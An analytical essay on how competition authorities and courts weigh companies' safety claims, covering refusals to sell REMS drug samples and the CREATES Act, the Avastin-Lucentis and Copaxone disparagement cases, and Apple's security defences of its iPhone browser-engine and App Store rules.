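The trial never took place. In July 2019, shortly before its merger with Bristol-Myers Squibb, Celgene agreed to pay Mylan $62 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019). ChemDiv's *Celgene backs out of $55M class action settlement* reports that Celgene withdrew from a parallel $55 million settlement with patients and insurers after 80 plaintiffs left it to sue on their own.

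Several insurers did sue, but had less success than Mylan. In June 2024 Judge Salas dismissed their complaints, which combined the refused samples with allegations about patents, sham lawsuits and a settlement with a generic maker. She found that the allegations failed whether "taken separately or as an overall scheme", according to *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which Sanofi filed in another case to support its own motion to dismiss. The same judge had sent one claim about Celgene's samples towards trial and rejected another, and no jury ever considered whether Celgene's safety reasons were genuine.

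### The case for refusing

The drug makers' best safety argument starts with the unusual risks of these drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) reports the view that REMS are rare, and that the FDA requires restricted distribution only for drugs it would otherwise keep off the market. A company selling such a drug has good reason to fear an accident in another company's laboratory. A single capsule of Thalomid taken during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects, and one such case could discredit a drug that cancer patients rely on. The company also answers to the FDA for how its programme works, and cannot easily judge whether another company's study is safe.

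But refusing to sell samples did little to reduce this risk. Bioequivalence studies involve small groups of volunteers under medical supervision, and investigators can exclude anyone who might become pregnant, whereas thousands of patients were already taking the drugs at home. Mylan maintained that sales to it posed no "additional risks", which is an overstatement because any extra handling adds some risk. An obvious less restrictive alternative was for the FDA to check the study's safeguards. The FDA was willing to do this, and in December 2014 it published a draft procedure for such checks.

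The generic makers also accused both companies of a double standard. Roxane alleged that Actelion had provided Tracleer and Zavesca to research organisations and other brand-name drug companies for clinical studies, outside the networks that served patients. Mylan made a similar allegation about Celgene and research organisations. If these allegations are true, the companies trusted other outsiders to handle the drugs safely but not potential competitors. The courts assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether the claims could go ahead.

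The companies' legal arguments were stronger than their safety arguments. Celgene told the court that it had never dealt with Mylan before and that a patent holder may withhold its product from sale. Some appeals courts outside New Jersey read *Trinko* as requiring earlier dealings. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Celgene's request for early review, objected in *WLF Asks Third Circuit to Clarify “Duty to Deal”* (2015) that the ruling would make businesses litigate claims from would-be rivals they had never dealt with. Celgene also pointed out that Congress had considered a duty to sell samples and left it out.

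The FTC had answers to all of this. Earlier dealings matter only as evidence that a sale would have been profitable, and Mylan had offered the full retail price. Congress has exempted testing for FDA approval from patent infringement. In *Otter Tail*, too, Congress had dropped a proposed duty to supply, but the Supreme Court still found liability. These answers are reasonable, but they concern competition law and required no knowledge of thalidomide.

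### A gap between two agencies

Neither agency made manufacturers sell samples, though the division of labour between them was sound in principle. The FDA had the scientists to judge whether a generic maker's study was safe, and the FTC had the lawyers and economists to judge whether a refusal harmed competition. The FDA's letters allowed a manufacturer to supply samples but did not oblige it to. Robins Kaplan, another law firm, quotes the FDA as saying that fairness in the market "would be best addressed by the FTC". The FTC told Congress in its *Prepared Statement* (2017) that some ways of using a REMS to delay generics would be "difficult to reach effectively under the antitrust laws today".

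Nobody knows exactly how often manufacturers refused. The FDA published a list of drugs for which generic makers had sent it inquiries about access, but an inquiry does not prove a refusal. The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate that REMS and other restricted distribution programmes cost the United States $5.4 billion a year, a third of it borne by the federal government. That estimate came from the generic industry's side, which had an interest in a high figure.

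### The CREATES Act

Congress closed the gap in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, short for Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples. For a drug with a strict REMS, the procedure has five steps, which Sharon Coleman, a lawyer at the FDA, sets out in a presentation (Coleman, in *Overview*):

1. The generic maker sends the FDA its study protocols, the consent documents for volunteers and its information materials. They must show protections comparable to those in the original's REMS.
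2. The FDA has 120 days to respond. If the protections are adequate, it issues a "covered product authorization", which also assures the original's manufacturer that selling the samples will not breach its REMS.
3. The generic maker sends the authorisation and a written request to a named officer of the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer has 31 days to deliver enough of the drug, at no more than the wholesale list price and without extra conditions.
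5. If it does not deliver, the generic maker can sue. A judge who finds for the generic maker must order the sale and award legal costs. If the manufacturer delayed without a legitimate business justification, or disobeyed the order, the judge adds a sum large enough to deter such conduct, up to the drug's revenue during the delay.

The FDA step does not apply to drugs without a strict REMS, and the 31 days run from the request. In either case, the generic maker does not have to prove that the manufacturer has a monopoly or meant to exclude anyone, the questions that had kept Mylan in court for five years.

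The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that neither it nor its distributors had any of the drug to sell, that the generic maker could have bought it without restrictions from wholesalers, or that the generic maker ignored a timely offer. None of these defences covers danger, so a manufacturer that thinks the FDA has misjudged a study cannot use that as a defence against an order to sell, though it might still cite its concern as a business justification when the judge considers the extra award. The Act also protects the manufacturer from liability if the generic maker fails to follow adequate safeguards, which removes one of the better reasons for refusing.

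Around the time of the FDA's 2022 guidance, Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counted 60 authorisations and only two denials since the Act passed. Generic makers could evidently design studies that met the FDA's standard, which weakens any claim that refusing to supply them was the only safe option. The count does not show how many manufacturers would have refused without the Act. The FDA has since taken down its list of access inquiries, and its *Access to Product Samples* explains that the list had served its purpose and that the law now directs complaints elsewhere.

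In the first lawsuit under the Act, which ended quickly, the generic maker Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics for samples of Galafold, a treatment for Fabry disease, a rare inherited illness. Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva’s Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act* reports that Teva dropped the suit once Amicus agreed to supply the quantities it requested. The judge therefore never had to decide what counts as a legitimate business justification for delay.

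## Avastin, Lucentis and Copaxone: spreading doubts about a rival drug's safety

A company can also hold back a cheaper medicine by persuading doctors that it is dangerous. In the American sample cases, the FDA could at least check a generic maker's study and approve its safeguards. European authorities had less to rely on in the dispute over Avastin. No medicines agency had authorised the drug for the use in question, and researchers were still comparing it with Lucentis while the companies were warning doctors about Avastin.

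### Two drugs from one laboratory

The American company Genentech developed Avastin (bevacizumab), an antibody that slows tumours by blocking VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. Excess blood vessels also cause the "wet" form of age-related macular degeneration (AMD), an eye disease that destroys central vision. Genentech therefore derived a smaller antibody, Lucentis (ranibizumab), for injection into the eye. The EU authorised Avastin for cancer in January 2005 and Lucentis for wet AMD in January 2007.

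Before Lucentis arrived, doctors noticed that cancer patients who also had wet AMD saw better when they took Avastin. They began to prescribe it "off-label", meaning for a use its authorisation did not cover, and hospitals split vials meant for cancer infusions into several small doses. In *Treatment for AMD*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the cost of an Avastin injection at €30 to €40, against €1,161 for Lucentis at its launch. In 2012 French health insurance reimbursed nearly €390 million for Lucentis, more than for any other outpatient medicine.

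Outside the United States, Roche sold Avastin and Novartis sold Lucentis, but the two apparent competitors were financially linked. Roche owned Genentech, which earned royalties on Lucentis, and Novartis held a third of the votes in Roche's parent company. Roche therefore stood to lose money if doctors treated eyes with Avastin instead of Lucentis, and it never applied to have Avastin authorised for that use.

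### What the trials found

Some of each drug passes from the eye into the bloodstream, where blocking VEGF might cause clots or strokes, and Avastin stays there longer. Splitting the vials could also introduce germs. In 2009 the French medicines agency advised caution because it had little safety data and suspected that doctors were not reporting most side effects of off-label use.

The Cour d'appel de Paris, which later heard the French case, went through the studies in date order in its *Arrêt du 16 février 2023* (2023). The earliest evidence came from American insurance records. In 2010 Curtis and colleagues found lower rates of death, heart attack and stroke among patients on Lucentis than among those on Avastin. In 2011 Gower and colleagues studied the records of 77,886 patients and found that those on Avastin had an 11% higher risk of death and a 57% higher risk of stroke from bleeding.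 Neither study assigned the drugs at random, and Gower's team warned that it lacked full information on smoking and blood pressure.

CATT, an American trial at 44 sites, and GEFAL, a French trial at 38, compared the two drugs directly. The drugs worked equally well on eyesight in both trials. The table gives the share of patients who had at least one serious adverse event. The CATT figures cover only events outside the eye.

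| Trial | Published | Avastin | Lucentis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CATT, after one year | May 2011 | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| CATT, after two years | July 2012 | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| GEFAL, after one year | November 2013 | 12.6% | 12.1% |

The gap in CATT was hard to interpret. If Avastin did harm by blocking VEGF in the blood, most of the extra cases should have been clots, strokes and similar events. But rates of death, heart attack and stroke were similar for the two drugs, and most of the extra cases were illnesses that nobody had linked to blocking VEGF. The trial was also too small to detect differences in rare events, and its investigators asked for more research. In 2013 the team behind IVAN, a British trial, pooled its results with CATT's. The combined figures seemed to confirm a higher risk with Avastin, but the researchers cautioned that the two trials' results were inconsistent with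 each other.

In 2014 Moja and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They combined nine trials, none sponsored by industry, with 3,665 patients in total. They found no difference between the two drugs in deaths or in serious adverse events overall during the first two years, except for digestive disorders. They called the evidence imprecise but concluded that any difference was probably small. A second review that year, by Solomon and colleagues, still found fewer serious events with Lucentis. Officials of the French medicines agency told the Autorité's investigators that Moja's review had been decisive on safety, and that a real scientific debate, including inside the agency, was settling by 2014. In 2015 the agency issued a temporary recommendation that let French doctors use Avastin for wet AMD, with strict rules on how to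 prepare it.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had meanwhile reviewed the official product information. For Avastin, the agency and the Commission added special warnings and precautions but did not change the list of adverse reactions. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the EMA concluded that it could not distinguish between the drugs in this class, and Lucentis received the same changes.

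Fear of Avastin was therefore reasonable in 2010 and 2011, but much less so after 2013. The authorities had to judge statements the companies made throughout this period.

### Italy and the Court of Justice

The Italian competition authority acted first. In February 2014 it fined Roche and Novartis about €180 million in total for an agreement that broke Article 101. According to the law firm Roschier (2018), the authority found that the companies had agreed to differentiate the two drugs artificially by manipulating perceptions of Avastin's risks. The companies appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, put several questions to the EU's top court.

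One question was whether Avastin and Lucentis were in the same market, since Avastin could hardly compete with Lucentis if using it in the eye was unlawful. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Hoffmann-La Roche* (2018) that a competition authority may treat an off-label medicine as a competitor if doctors actually use it as a substitute. Italy's health service had paid for Avastin as an eye treatment for years. Medicines regulators and the courts decide whether a product complies with the rules on making and selling medicines, and the competition authority must take account of any such decisions.

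The Court held that two companies restrict competition "by object" if they agree to spread misleading information about a drug's side effects to protect a competing drug, even when the science is uncertain. Nobody then has to prove the effects of the agreement. The information would be misleading if it was incomplete or inaccurate and the companies had two aims: to mislead the EMA and the Commission into adding adverse reactions to Avastin's product information, which would give the companies material for a publicity campaign, and to exaggerate the public's perception of the risk. On the second aim, the Court took into account that the EMA had added only warnings and precautions. It left the Italian court to check whether the companies had these aims, and ruled out any exemption because misleading information cannot be indispensable to a benefit for consumers.

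The Court also noted that EU law requires the company that holds a medicine's authorisation to monitor and report its side effects, even for off-label use. Roche had that duty for Avastin and Novartis did not, so a joint campaign suggested some purpose other than drug safety.

An authority without pharmacologists can apply much of this test, because it can read company documents and compare them with the EMA's decisions. It has much less evidence to use when no agency has examined the question. In July 2019 the Council of State dismissed the companies' appeals.

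### The French fine and the two appeals

In September 2020 the French authority fined Novartis €385 million, and Roche and Genentech together nearly €60 million. Under Article 102, it treated the three firms as jointly dominant because of their shareholdings and licences. It found that Novartis had run an organised campaign from March 2008 until November 2013, when Bayer's competing drug Eylea reached the French market. It also found that all three had tried to obstruct the health authorities' efforts to make off-label use safe.

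The evidence came largely from raids on the companies in April 2014. In a sales review of April 2008, for example, Novartis credited its representatives with reducing the number of centres using Avastin by eight. The company also reminded doctors that they could face legal liability if an off-label injection went wrong. The Autorité mainly objected that Novartis presented information selectively, dwelling on a study's weaknesses only when the results were favourable or neutral to Avastin, and publicising the changes to Avastin's product information without mentioning that Lucentis had received the same ones.

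Novartis replied that accusing anyone of exaggerating a medical risk took scientific expertise, which the Autorité did not have and the law had given to the medicines agency. The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this argument in February 2023. It held that the Autorité had compared what Novartis said with what the studies reported, without judging the science. The distinction is useful but less clear than it sounds, because deciding which omitted caveat matters takes some understanding of the study.

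The court nevertheless found no infringement. French appeal judges, unlike the EU courts, can correct more than manifest errors, and the Paris judges reread the documents themselves. They first shortened the period under consideration. A law that took effect on 31 December 2011 allowed off-label prescribing only where no suitable authorised medicine existed. Because Lucentis was such a medicine, the court considered that Avastin no longer competed with it and that nothing the companies said after that date could count. This excluded the two-year CATT results, IVAN, GEFAL and the product information, and with them much of the evidence of selective quotation.

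For the remaining years the court applied a test from free speech law. A company may discredit a rival's product if the matter is of general interest, the statements have a sufficient factual basis, and the company expresses them with some restraint. The judges thought Novartis met all three conditions. The public had reason to care about off-label medicines, because France was in the middle of a scandal over deaths linked to Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors had widely prescribed for weight loss. The studies available by 2011 pointed to extra risks with Avastin. Novartis had written only that differences between the drugs "could suggest" side effects, and several doctors had told investigators that they did not find the sales representatives misleading. The court considered Novartis's commercial motive irrelevant.

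In June 2025 the president of the Autorité won most of a further appeal. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, agreed in its *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025) that prescribing Avastin for wet AMD had become unlawful at the end of 2011. But it held that competition law also protects potential competition. The lower court in Paris should therefore have asked whether Avastin still had a real chance of returning to the market, given that Novartis saw it as a competitor, published trials supported it, and from December 2012 another law provided for exceptions where an authorised medicine would weigh heavily on public spending.

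The disagreement over the warnings was more about law than science. All sides agreed that Novartis's sales documents from 2008 to 2011 contained no false information. The Autorité believed that a company can mislead by selecting accurate statements one-sidedly. The Paris court asked whether each statement was well founded and moderately worded, and if so treated it as legitimate debate. The Cour de cassation ruled that this was the wrong test, because whether a dominant firm's statements are an abuse depends solely on the criteria of Article 102, which include the firm's aims, the context and the likely effect on rivals. Freedom of expression is considered afterwards, as a limit on whether the state may punish the abuse and how severely. The Cour de cassation also ruled that the Paris court should have considered whether Novartis, which had no duty to report on Avastin's safety, was trying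 to keep doctors from using it.

The Cour de cassation sent the case back to the Paris court, where different judges must decide it again. The Cour de cassation did not rule that the campaign was unlawful, and no new ruling appears to have followed.

### Testing the companies' concern

The Paris judges described Novartis's remarks about Avastin's missing authorisation as purely objective. The remarks were accurate, but Avastin lacked an authorisation because Roche had chosen not to apply for one. The Autorité accepted that the law allowed this choice. Even so, the missing authorisation was poor evidence that Avastin was dangerous, because it resulted from Roche's own decision and Roche benefited from it.

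If the companies were concerned about missing data, they could have helped to supply it. In February 2008 the French medicines agency asked Roche for twenty vials of Avastin and some laboratory materials, to check that the drug remained stable before the GEFAL trial began. Roche delivered them almost sixteen months later. The Cour d'appel de Paris accepted that this had delayed the trial but found no harm to competition, because even without the delay the results would have appeared only in January 2012, after the law had changed. The Cour de cassation rejected this reasoning too, holding that the appeal judges should have assessed Roche's conduct by its potential effect at the time.

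Frightening doctors away from Avastin would have spared some patients whatever risk it carried, but it did nothing to protect those who still received it. The 2015 rules on preparing the injections directly addressed contamination, the least disputed danger.

The Autorité's decision left out testimony that cast doubt on one of its findings. The Autorité blamed the companies for influencing a July 2012 instruction in which the health ministry banned the repackaging of Avastin for use in the eye. According to Roche's summary, which the Autorité did not dispute, a ministry official had told the Autorité's board that the instruction simply restated the law.

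A letter that Roche sent to the medicines agency on 26 May 2011 also shows how easily lawyers can miss a technical point. Roche had shown a draft to a professor who was vice-chair of the agency's authorisation committee, and he objected to its use of CATT. He wrote that the only difference was in a mixed group of illnesses, mainly digestive, and that its p-value of 0.04 would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drugs were equally safe. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance.) Roche left this point out of the letter, and the court excused the omission, partly because the professor had called his own remarks harsh and perhaps a little unfair.

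As quoted in the judgment, the letter also gave a p-value of 0.004, ten times smaller than the published one. CATT's 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks ran from 1.01 to 1.66, and an interval that barely excludes 1 goes with a p-value just under 0.05. The judgment may have miscopied the figure. If the error was Roche's, its letter to a regulator made the evidence against Avastin look much stronger than it was. The court noted that nobody had accused Roche of misreporting the studies' conclusions.

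### Copaxone

The European Commission had an easier task with Teva, an Israeli company that sells Copaxone (glatiramer acetate) for multiple sclerosis. In October 2024 it fined Teva €462.6 million for abusing its dominance in seven EU countries. The fine covered both Teva's misuse of the patent system to prolong its protection and its campaign against a competing glatiramer medicine. The Commission treated the two as a single infringement, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *European Commission issues first fine for abusive patent game playing and disparagement*. The amount therefore does not show how seriously the Commission took the campaign alone.

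Teva spread doubts about the competing drug's safety and efficacy among doctors and the national officials who decide on prices and reimbursement, even though health authorities had approved the drug, as Pharma Manufacturing reported in *European Commission slaps Teva with $491M fine for blocking MS drug competition* (2024). Because those authorities had already decided whether the two products were equivalent, the Commission could compare Teva's messages with their findings and did not need to settle the question itself.

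Novartis had relied on the same distinction in its defence, arguing that French law establishes a generic's equivalence to the original drug, whereas nobody had certified Avastin for use in the eye. The Paris court accepted that it could not judge the two situations by the same standard.

Teva did have some reason for doubt, though, because glatiramer is a mixture of synthetic protein chains of varying length, which is harder to copy exactly than a simple chemical. Regulators knew this when they approved the competing medicine, so a company that still disagreed needed new evidence. Teva said it would appeal, but the General Court does not appear to have ruled yet, so no judge has confirmed the Commission's use of the agencies' findings.

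The Commission had closed an earlier disparagement case, against the Swiss company Vifor, in July 2024 without a fine.

### Whether such cases silence honest warnings

Companies are often the first to learn of a medicine's side effects, and large fines could discourage them from disclosing those effects. After the Teva decision, the law firm Cooley asked in *A Rising EU Antitrust Enforcement Tide* (2024) where the line between lawful and unlawful competition now lies. Wolters Kluwer's *Misleading Information and Competition Law* describes Roche and Novartis as licensees that alerted regulators to possible harm. A company that does this in good faith deserves protection.

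The French case partly supports this worry. The Autorité punished Roche partly for its letter of May 2011. It answered a question from the medicines agency, cited studies the agency already knew, and mentioned that CATT was too small to detect rare events and that Gower's study lacked important data. The agency had its own scientists and could correct any bias, so punishing such letters does little to protect regulators and may deprive them of information. Because the Cour de cassation annulled the ruling that had cleared the letter, Roche could still face a penalty for it. Companies also cannot easily predict the outcome when the Autorité and an appeal court read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions, years after the science has settled.

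The worry is weaker for campaigns aimed at doctors, who have less time and data than a regulator. In 2008 Novartis prepared the message that Avastin's "safety as a treatment for wet AMD is unknown". This was true, and doctors needed to know it. But it was also an effective way to sell Lucentis, which cost about thirty times as much, when sales representatives repeated it alongside reminders of legal liability. Exaggerated warnings also harm other patients, because a health service that spends more on the expensive drug has less to spend on them.

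Every company that warns about a competitor's product stands to gain from the warning, so a rule against all commercially motivated warnings would silence true and false ones alike. The Cour de cassation held that anti-competitive intent is relevant but not sufficient on its own. An honest company can also protect itself fairly well by sending the regulator all its data, including results that favour the competitor, and telling doctors what the regulator concluded about both products. EU medicines law already requires a company's public safety statements about its own drug to be objective and not misleading, so for Roche the competition cases mainly increased the penalty for breaching an existing duty. Companies that warn about someone else's drug, as Novartis did, face most of the new risk.

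Nobody appears to have measured whether companies have reported fewer safety concerns since the Italian fine.

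## Apple: security claims tested by a hired security firm and by rival experts in court

In the disputes over medicines, an agency with its own scientists could usually give some assessment of the danger. No agency approves phone software before people use it, so a competition authority has no official finding to rely on when Apple says that a rule protects iPhone users. Two bodies have examined such claims in depth. The CMA hired a security firm to advise it and rejected Apple's defence of the rule that every iPhone browser must use Apple's own engine. A federal judge in California heard experts for both sides and accepted Apple's defence of a different rule, that iPhone apps must come from Apple's App Store.

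### The engine inside every iPhone browser

A browser engine turns the code of a web page into the page a person sees. Three are in wide use: Apple's WebKit, Google's Blink, and Gecko, from the non-profit Mozilla. Since 2008 Apple has required every browser on the iPhone to use the copy of WebKit built into iOS, the phone's operating system. Chrome on an iPhone therefore puts Google's menus and buttons on top of Apple's engine. Apple has no such rule for Macs.

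Engines are a security problem because they run unvetted code from websites. An attacker who finds a flaw in an engine can write a page that takes control of it. Browser makers limit the damage with a sandbox, which confines the engine to a small part of the device. Blink adds site isolation, which runs each website in a separate process, so a malicious page that breaks the engine still cannot easily read a bank account open in another tab. WebKit did not offer site isolation, and one browser company told the CMA that its browser had the feature on every operating system except iOS.

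Patching speed matters as much as design. Attackers prize a "zero-day", a flaw for which no fix exists yet. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an "n-day", which attackers can still use against anyone who has not installed the update. A user's exposure depends on how long the maker takes to write the fix and how long the fix takes to reach the phone. Apple traditionally released WebKit fixes in updates to the whole of iOS, which users often put off because the phone is unusable for several minutes during installation.

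Apple earns money from the rule. Google pays it a share of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari, Apple's browser. Safari had 88% of browser use on British iPhones in 2024, according to the CMA's *Mobile Browsers and Cloud Gaming* (2025). Better engines would also help web apps, which run in a browser and pay Apple no commission, compete with apps from the App Store.

### RET2's advice

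The CMA first studied the rule in a year-long market study of phones, a general inquiry that does not involve accusing anyone of breaking the law. In 2022 it commissioned advice from RET2 Systems, a computer security consultancy. RET2 had experience attacking browsers and had published an account of breaking into Safari for a hacking contest in 2018.

RET2 thought browsers were a small danger to most people. An attack on an up-to-date browser engine costs millions of dollars to develop, so almost only governments use such attacks, against perhaps hundreds of people worldwide. Ordinary users are far more likely to install a malicious app than to be attacked this way. People with an outdated engine are the most exposed through their browsers.

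RET2 then compared the three engines' defences and considered them all very secure for the average user. Apple links WebKit's defences to the iPhone's chips, which RET2 regarded as one of several ways to secure an engine. An engine like Blink could offer comparable protection without such links, and *Appendix F*, the technical annex to the market study, gives site isolation as an example. According to the CMA's *Mobile Ecosystems Final Report* of 2022, RET2 concluded that letting dedicated browser apps use Blink and Gecko was "highly unlikely to materially worsen security".

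Some of RET2's advice also supported Apple. RET2 considered it important that Apple could protect every app that displays web pages by fixing WebKit once, and warned that letting any app use its own engine would lead to more fragmentation and weaker security. The CMA accepted this and criticised only the ban on other engines in dedicated browsers.

RET2's conclusion about rival engines on iPhones was a prediction, because Apple's rule prevents anyone from testing one there. The firm's only direct comparison of the engines dated from 2018, when it tried "fuzzing", which means feeding software malformed input until something breaks. It found several flaws in WebKit but almost none in Blink or Gecko. The CMA acknowledged that some of its evidence on testing was several years old. It published only a summary of RET2's advice, so outsiders cannot see how the firm reached its conclusions.

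### Counting flaws

The CMA tried to check the engines' records with public data, and it collected more of this data in an appendix to its provisional decision, *Mobile Browsers and Cloud Gaming* (2024). Some of the figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies.

| Measure | Safari and WebKit | Chrome and its shared code, Chromium | Firefox |
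| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found by Project Zero, 2019–2023 | 35 | 86 | 9 |
| Average days to fix them | 72 | 35 | 44 |
| All published flaws, 2022–2023 | 81 | 653 | 334 |
| Flaws known to have been used in attacks, 2022–2023 | 15 | 27 | 8 |
| Average days between main versions, 2022–2023 | 47 | 31 | 29 |

These measures gave mixed results for WebKit. It had far fewer published flaws, but its makers took longer to fix those that Project Zero reported and released new versions less often. RET2 had explained that counts of published flaws are weak evidence of how secure a program is, because nobody can measure how many flaws it contains and a team that searches harder finds more. The CMA also had confidential data from the companies, which showed Google fixing security bugs fastest and Mozilla slowest, with Apple in between, whereas Apple was the slowest in Project Zero's data.

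The CMA's own calculations were rough. For the most serious bugs in the public trackers, it gave average repair times of 95 days for WebKit, 7 for Blink and 8 for Firefox. It averaged the 2022 and 2023 averages, although the number of bugs differed between the years. Averaging over all the bugs gives about 100, 8 and 7 days, which leaves WebKit far behind but puts Firefox ahead of Blink. The companies also grade seriousness differently, and many of the bugs had nothing to do with security. The CMA also changed how it measured updates. In 2022 it had found just under 10 days between Chrome updates on Android and about 20 between updates on iOS. The later, longer intervals cover only main versions and leave out the smaller updates that often carry urgent fixes.

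None of this misled the CMA much, because it said both times that it placed no significant weight on the comparison. It was right to discount the data, but that left it relying mainly on RET2's opinion and on what interested companies told it.

### Apple's replies

After the market study, the CMA opened a full market investigation under an independent four-member group. The group held two sets of hearings with Apple and with Google, and published its emerging views for comment before deciding. During this process, Apple disputed the idea that browsers posed little danger. It argued that a rare attack can still be catastrophic, and that criminals use n-day flaws to take over large numbers of devices at once.

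Apple's best evidence concerned outdated browsers on Android, where each browser company decides when to update its engine. In March 2024 Apple checked the 38 most downloaded browsers in Britain's Google Play Store and found that 30 used an outdated engine. A browser running a version of Chromium more than six years old would have 1,781 known flaws, 48 of which attackers had used. Apple added that the CMA had compared WebKit only with Chrome and Firefox, the browsers most likely to be up to date, whereas a phone maker has to plan for browsers whose developers are slow to update them.

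Some of Apple's other evidence was weaker. It cited the prices buyers pay for ways to break into phones, which were $2.5 million to $3.5 million through Safari and $2 million to $3 million through Chrome. The CMA answered that the price also depends on demand, which may be higher for iPhones because their owners tend to be richer. Apple also cited reports by the equipment maker Nokia that found much less malware on iPhones than on Android phones, but the 2023 report attributed almost all of that malware to disguised apps, so it is weak evidence about browser engines.

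Apple also cited a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave totals of 3,795 for Chrome and its engine and 2,627 for Safari and WebKit. The whole catalogue had fewer than 1,500 entries at the time, and the CMA itself counted about 50 browser flaws in it for a two-year period. Apple must have counted something else, probably all published flaws. The CMA repeated Apple's totals without pointing this out.

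The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, supported parts of Apple's case. It told the CMA that some browser companies might be unwilling or unable to provide good security, and that those using somebody else's engine may be slower to pass on fixes. It also said that a company that makes both the operating system and the browser can potentially protect users better, because it can adjust both. The CMA did not report whether the agency thought Apple's rule was necessary.

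### The 2025 decision

In March 2025 the CMA accepted that the rule keeps outdated engines off iPhones and lets Apple block risky features in every browser at once, and that the link between WebKit and Apple's chips probably helps too. But it concluded that Apple could manage the risks in other ways, such as admitting only trusted engine makers and requiring them to install fixes within a set time. Apple could also open its hardware protections to them, as it had already begun to do in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires it to allow other engines.

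The CMA also found that the rule may harm security, because browser companies cannot add protections that WebKit lacks and have to wait for Apple's updates. One company said that Safari on iPhones had only recently gained a defence against malicious code that the company had introduced six years earlier. Apple replied that extra protections in one browser help only that browser's users, whereas WebKit gives everyone a high minimum level of protection. The CMA expected competition to spread improvements to other browsers, which is plausible but hard to verify in advance.

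The UK's Competition and Markets Authority dropped one of its earlier arguments. In 2022 it had objected that iPhone users could not switch to a safer browser while WebKit had an unpatched flaw. By 2025 it considered this a minor problem, since few users would know about the flaw.

The statement that the rival engines "perform similarly" to WebKit on security goes further than the evidence. The CMA had said it was difficult to draw firm conclusions from the data, and a failure to find a difference in such poor data does not show that the engines are equal. The finding that milder safeguards would probably work is better supported. It rests on RET2's advice, on Apple's own arrangements in the EU, and on the Mac, where other engines already run. But nobody had yet tested update deadlines on a large number of iPhone browsers. Apple would also enforce the deadlines, which would again give it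 power over its rivals.

The group doubted that its existing powers could provide an effective remedy. It recommended that the CMA's board consider acting under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the authority designate very powerful platforms and then set rules for them. The CMA designated Apple in October 2025. Designation alone did not change anything for browsers, because the CMA must consult on each requirement before imposing it. In February 2026 it proposed to accept commitments from Apple on how it reviews and ranks apps and how it handles requests for access to iPhone features. The CMA does not appear to have required Apple to allow other browser engines.

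### Three computer scientists in Oakland

The American case began in August 2020, when Epic Games added its own payment system to Fortnite, Apple removed the game from the App Store, and Epic sued. Apple lets iPhone users install apps only from its store, with narrow exceptions such as companies' internal apps. Installing an app from anywhere else is called sideloading. Apple's staff review apps before they appear in the store. Apple argued that reviewing apps and limiting users to one store kept malware and fraud off iPhones.

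Epic's main security expert, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens, testified that an iPhone's security comes mostly from its operating system, which confines each app to its own sandbox wherever the app came from, and that human review adds little. Epic also called Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech, who criticised Apple's review and argued that others could do the same work. Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, testifying for Apple, replied that an operating system cannot recognise deception. If an app poses as a bank and the user types in a password, no software protection has failed, but a human reviewer may notice the fake.

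The experts had little data that separated the effect of Apple's app review from other differences between iPhones and Android phones. Apple's side relied on industry reports that found far more malware on Android, which permits sideloading, but Android also has many manufacturers and slower updates. Apple's head of app review testified that, after automated checks, about 500 people handled about 100,000 submissions a week, which comes to about 40 per reviewer per working day. Before the trial, Epic Games (2021) quoted an Apple fraud engineer who compared the review to bringing "a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". Apple (2021) contended in its own filing that Google was tightening its screening and moving towards a system like Apple's.

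Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided the case without a jury. In her *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), she wrote that there was "little dispute" that completely unrestricted sideloading would increase malware (quoted by MacStories). She found that a single store improves security in the "narrow" sense of protecting against malicious software and similar attacks, mainly by stopping "social engineering", the trickery that Rubin had described. Mickens's argument about the operating system did not rebut this finding, because a sandbox cannot protect people who are tricked into trusting an attacker.

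She was less impressed by Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software. Epic had asked why iPhones needed a single store when Mac users could install programs from anywhere. Federighi answered that the Mac had a level of malware that Apple found unacceptable. The judge observed that he had raised this for the first time at trial, that Apple collected malware data for the Mac but not for the iPhone, and that Apple had long advertised the Mac as safe. She suggested that he was "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument" and gave his testimony on the subject little weight. She could do this without any knowledge of computer security, by comparing his testimony with what Apple had said before.

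### Why Apple's defence succeeded

Under the rule of reason, Apple had to show that its restrictions benefited competition, and it described security as a feature that sells phones. It argued that people who want a closed, carefully checked phone can buy an iPhone, and those who want more freedom can buy an Android phone. Apple thus avoided the mistake of the engineers' society in 1978, which had argued that competition itself was dangerous. The judge accepted Apple's argument, and the federal appeals court agreed in April 2023.

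Epic then had to prove that a less restrictive alternative would be virtually as effective without costing significantly more. It proposed the Mac's system, "notarisation", in which Apple scans a program automatically and the developer then distributes it. Federighi conceded that Apple could also have people review an app and then return it to the developer for sale elsewhere. The judge considered such models technically achievable, but Epic had not shown that they would meet the legal test. Apple's defence succeeded partly because, as the appeals court noted, Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid for reviewing apps sold in other stores.

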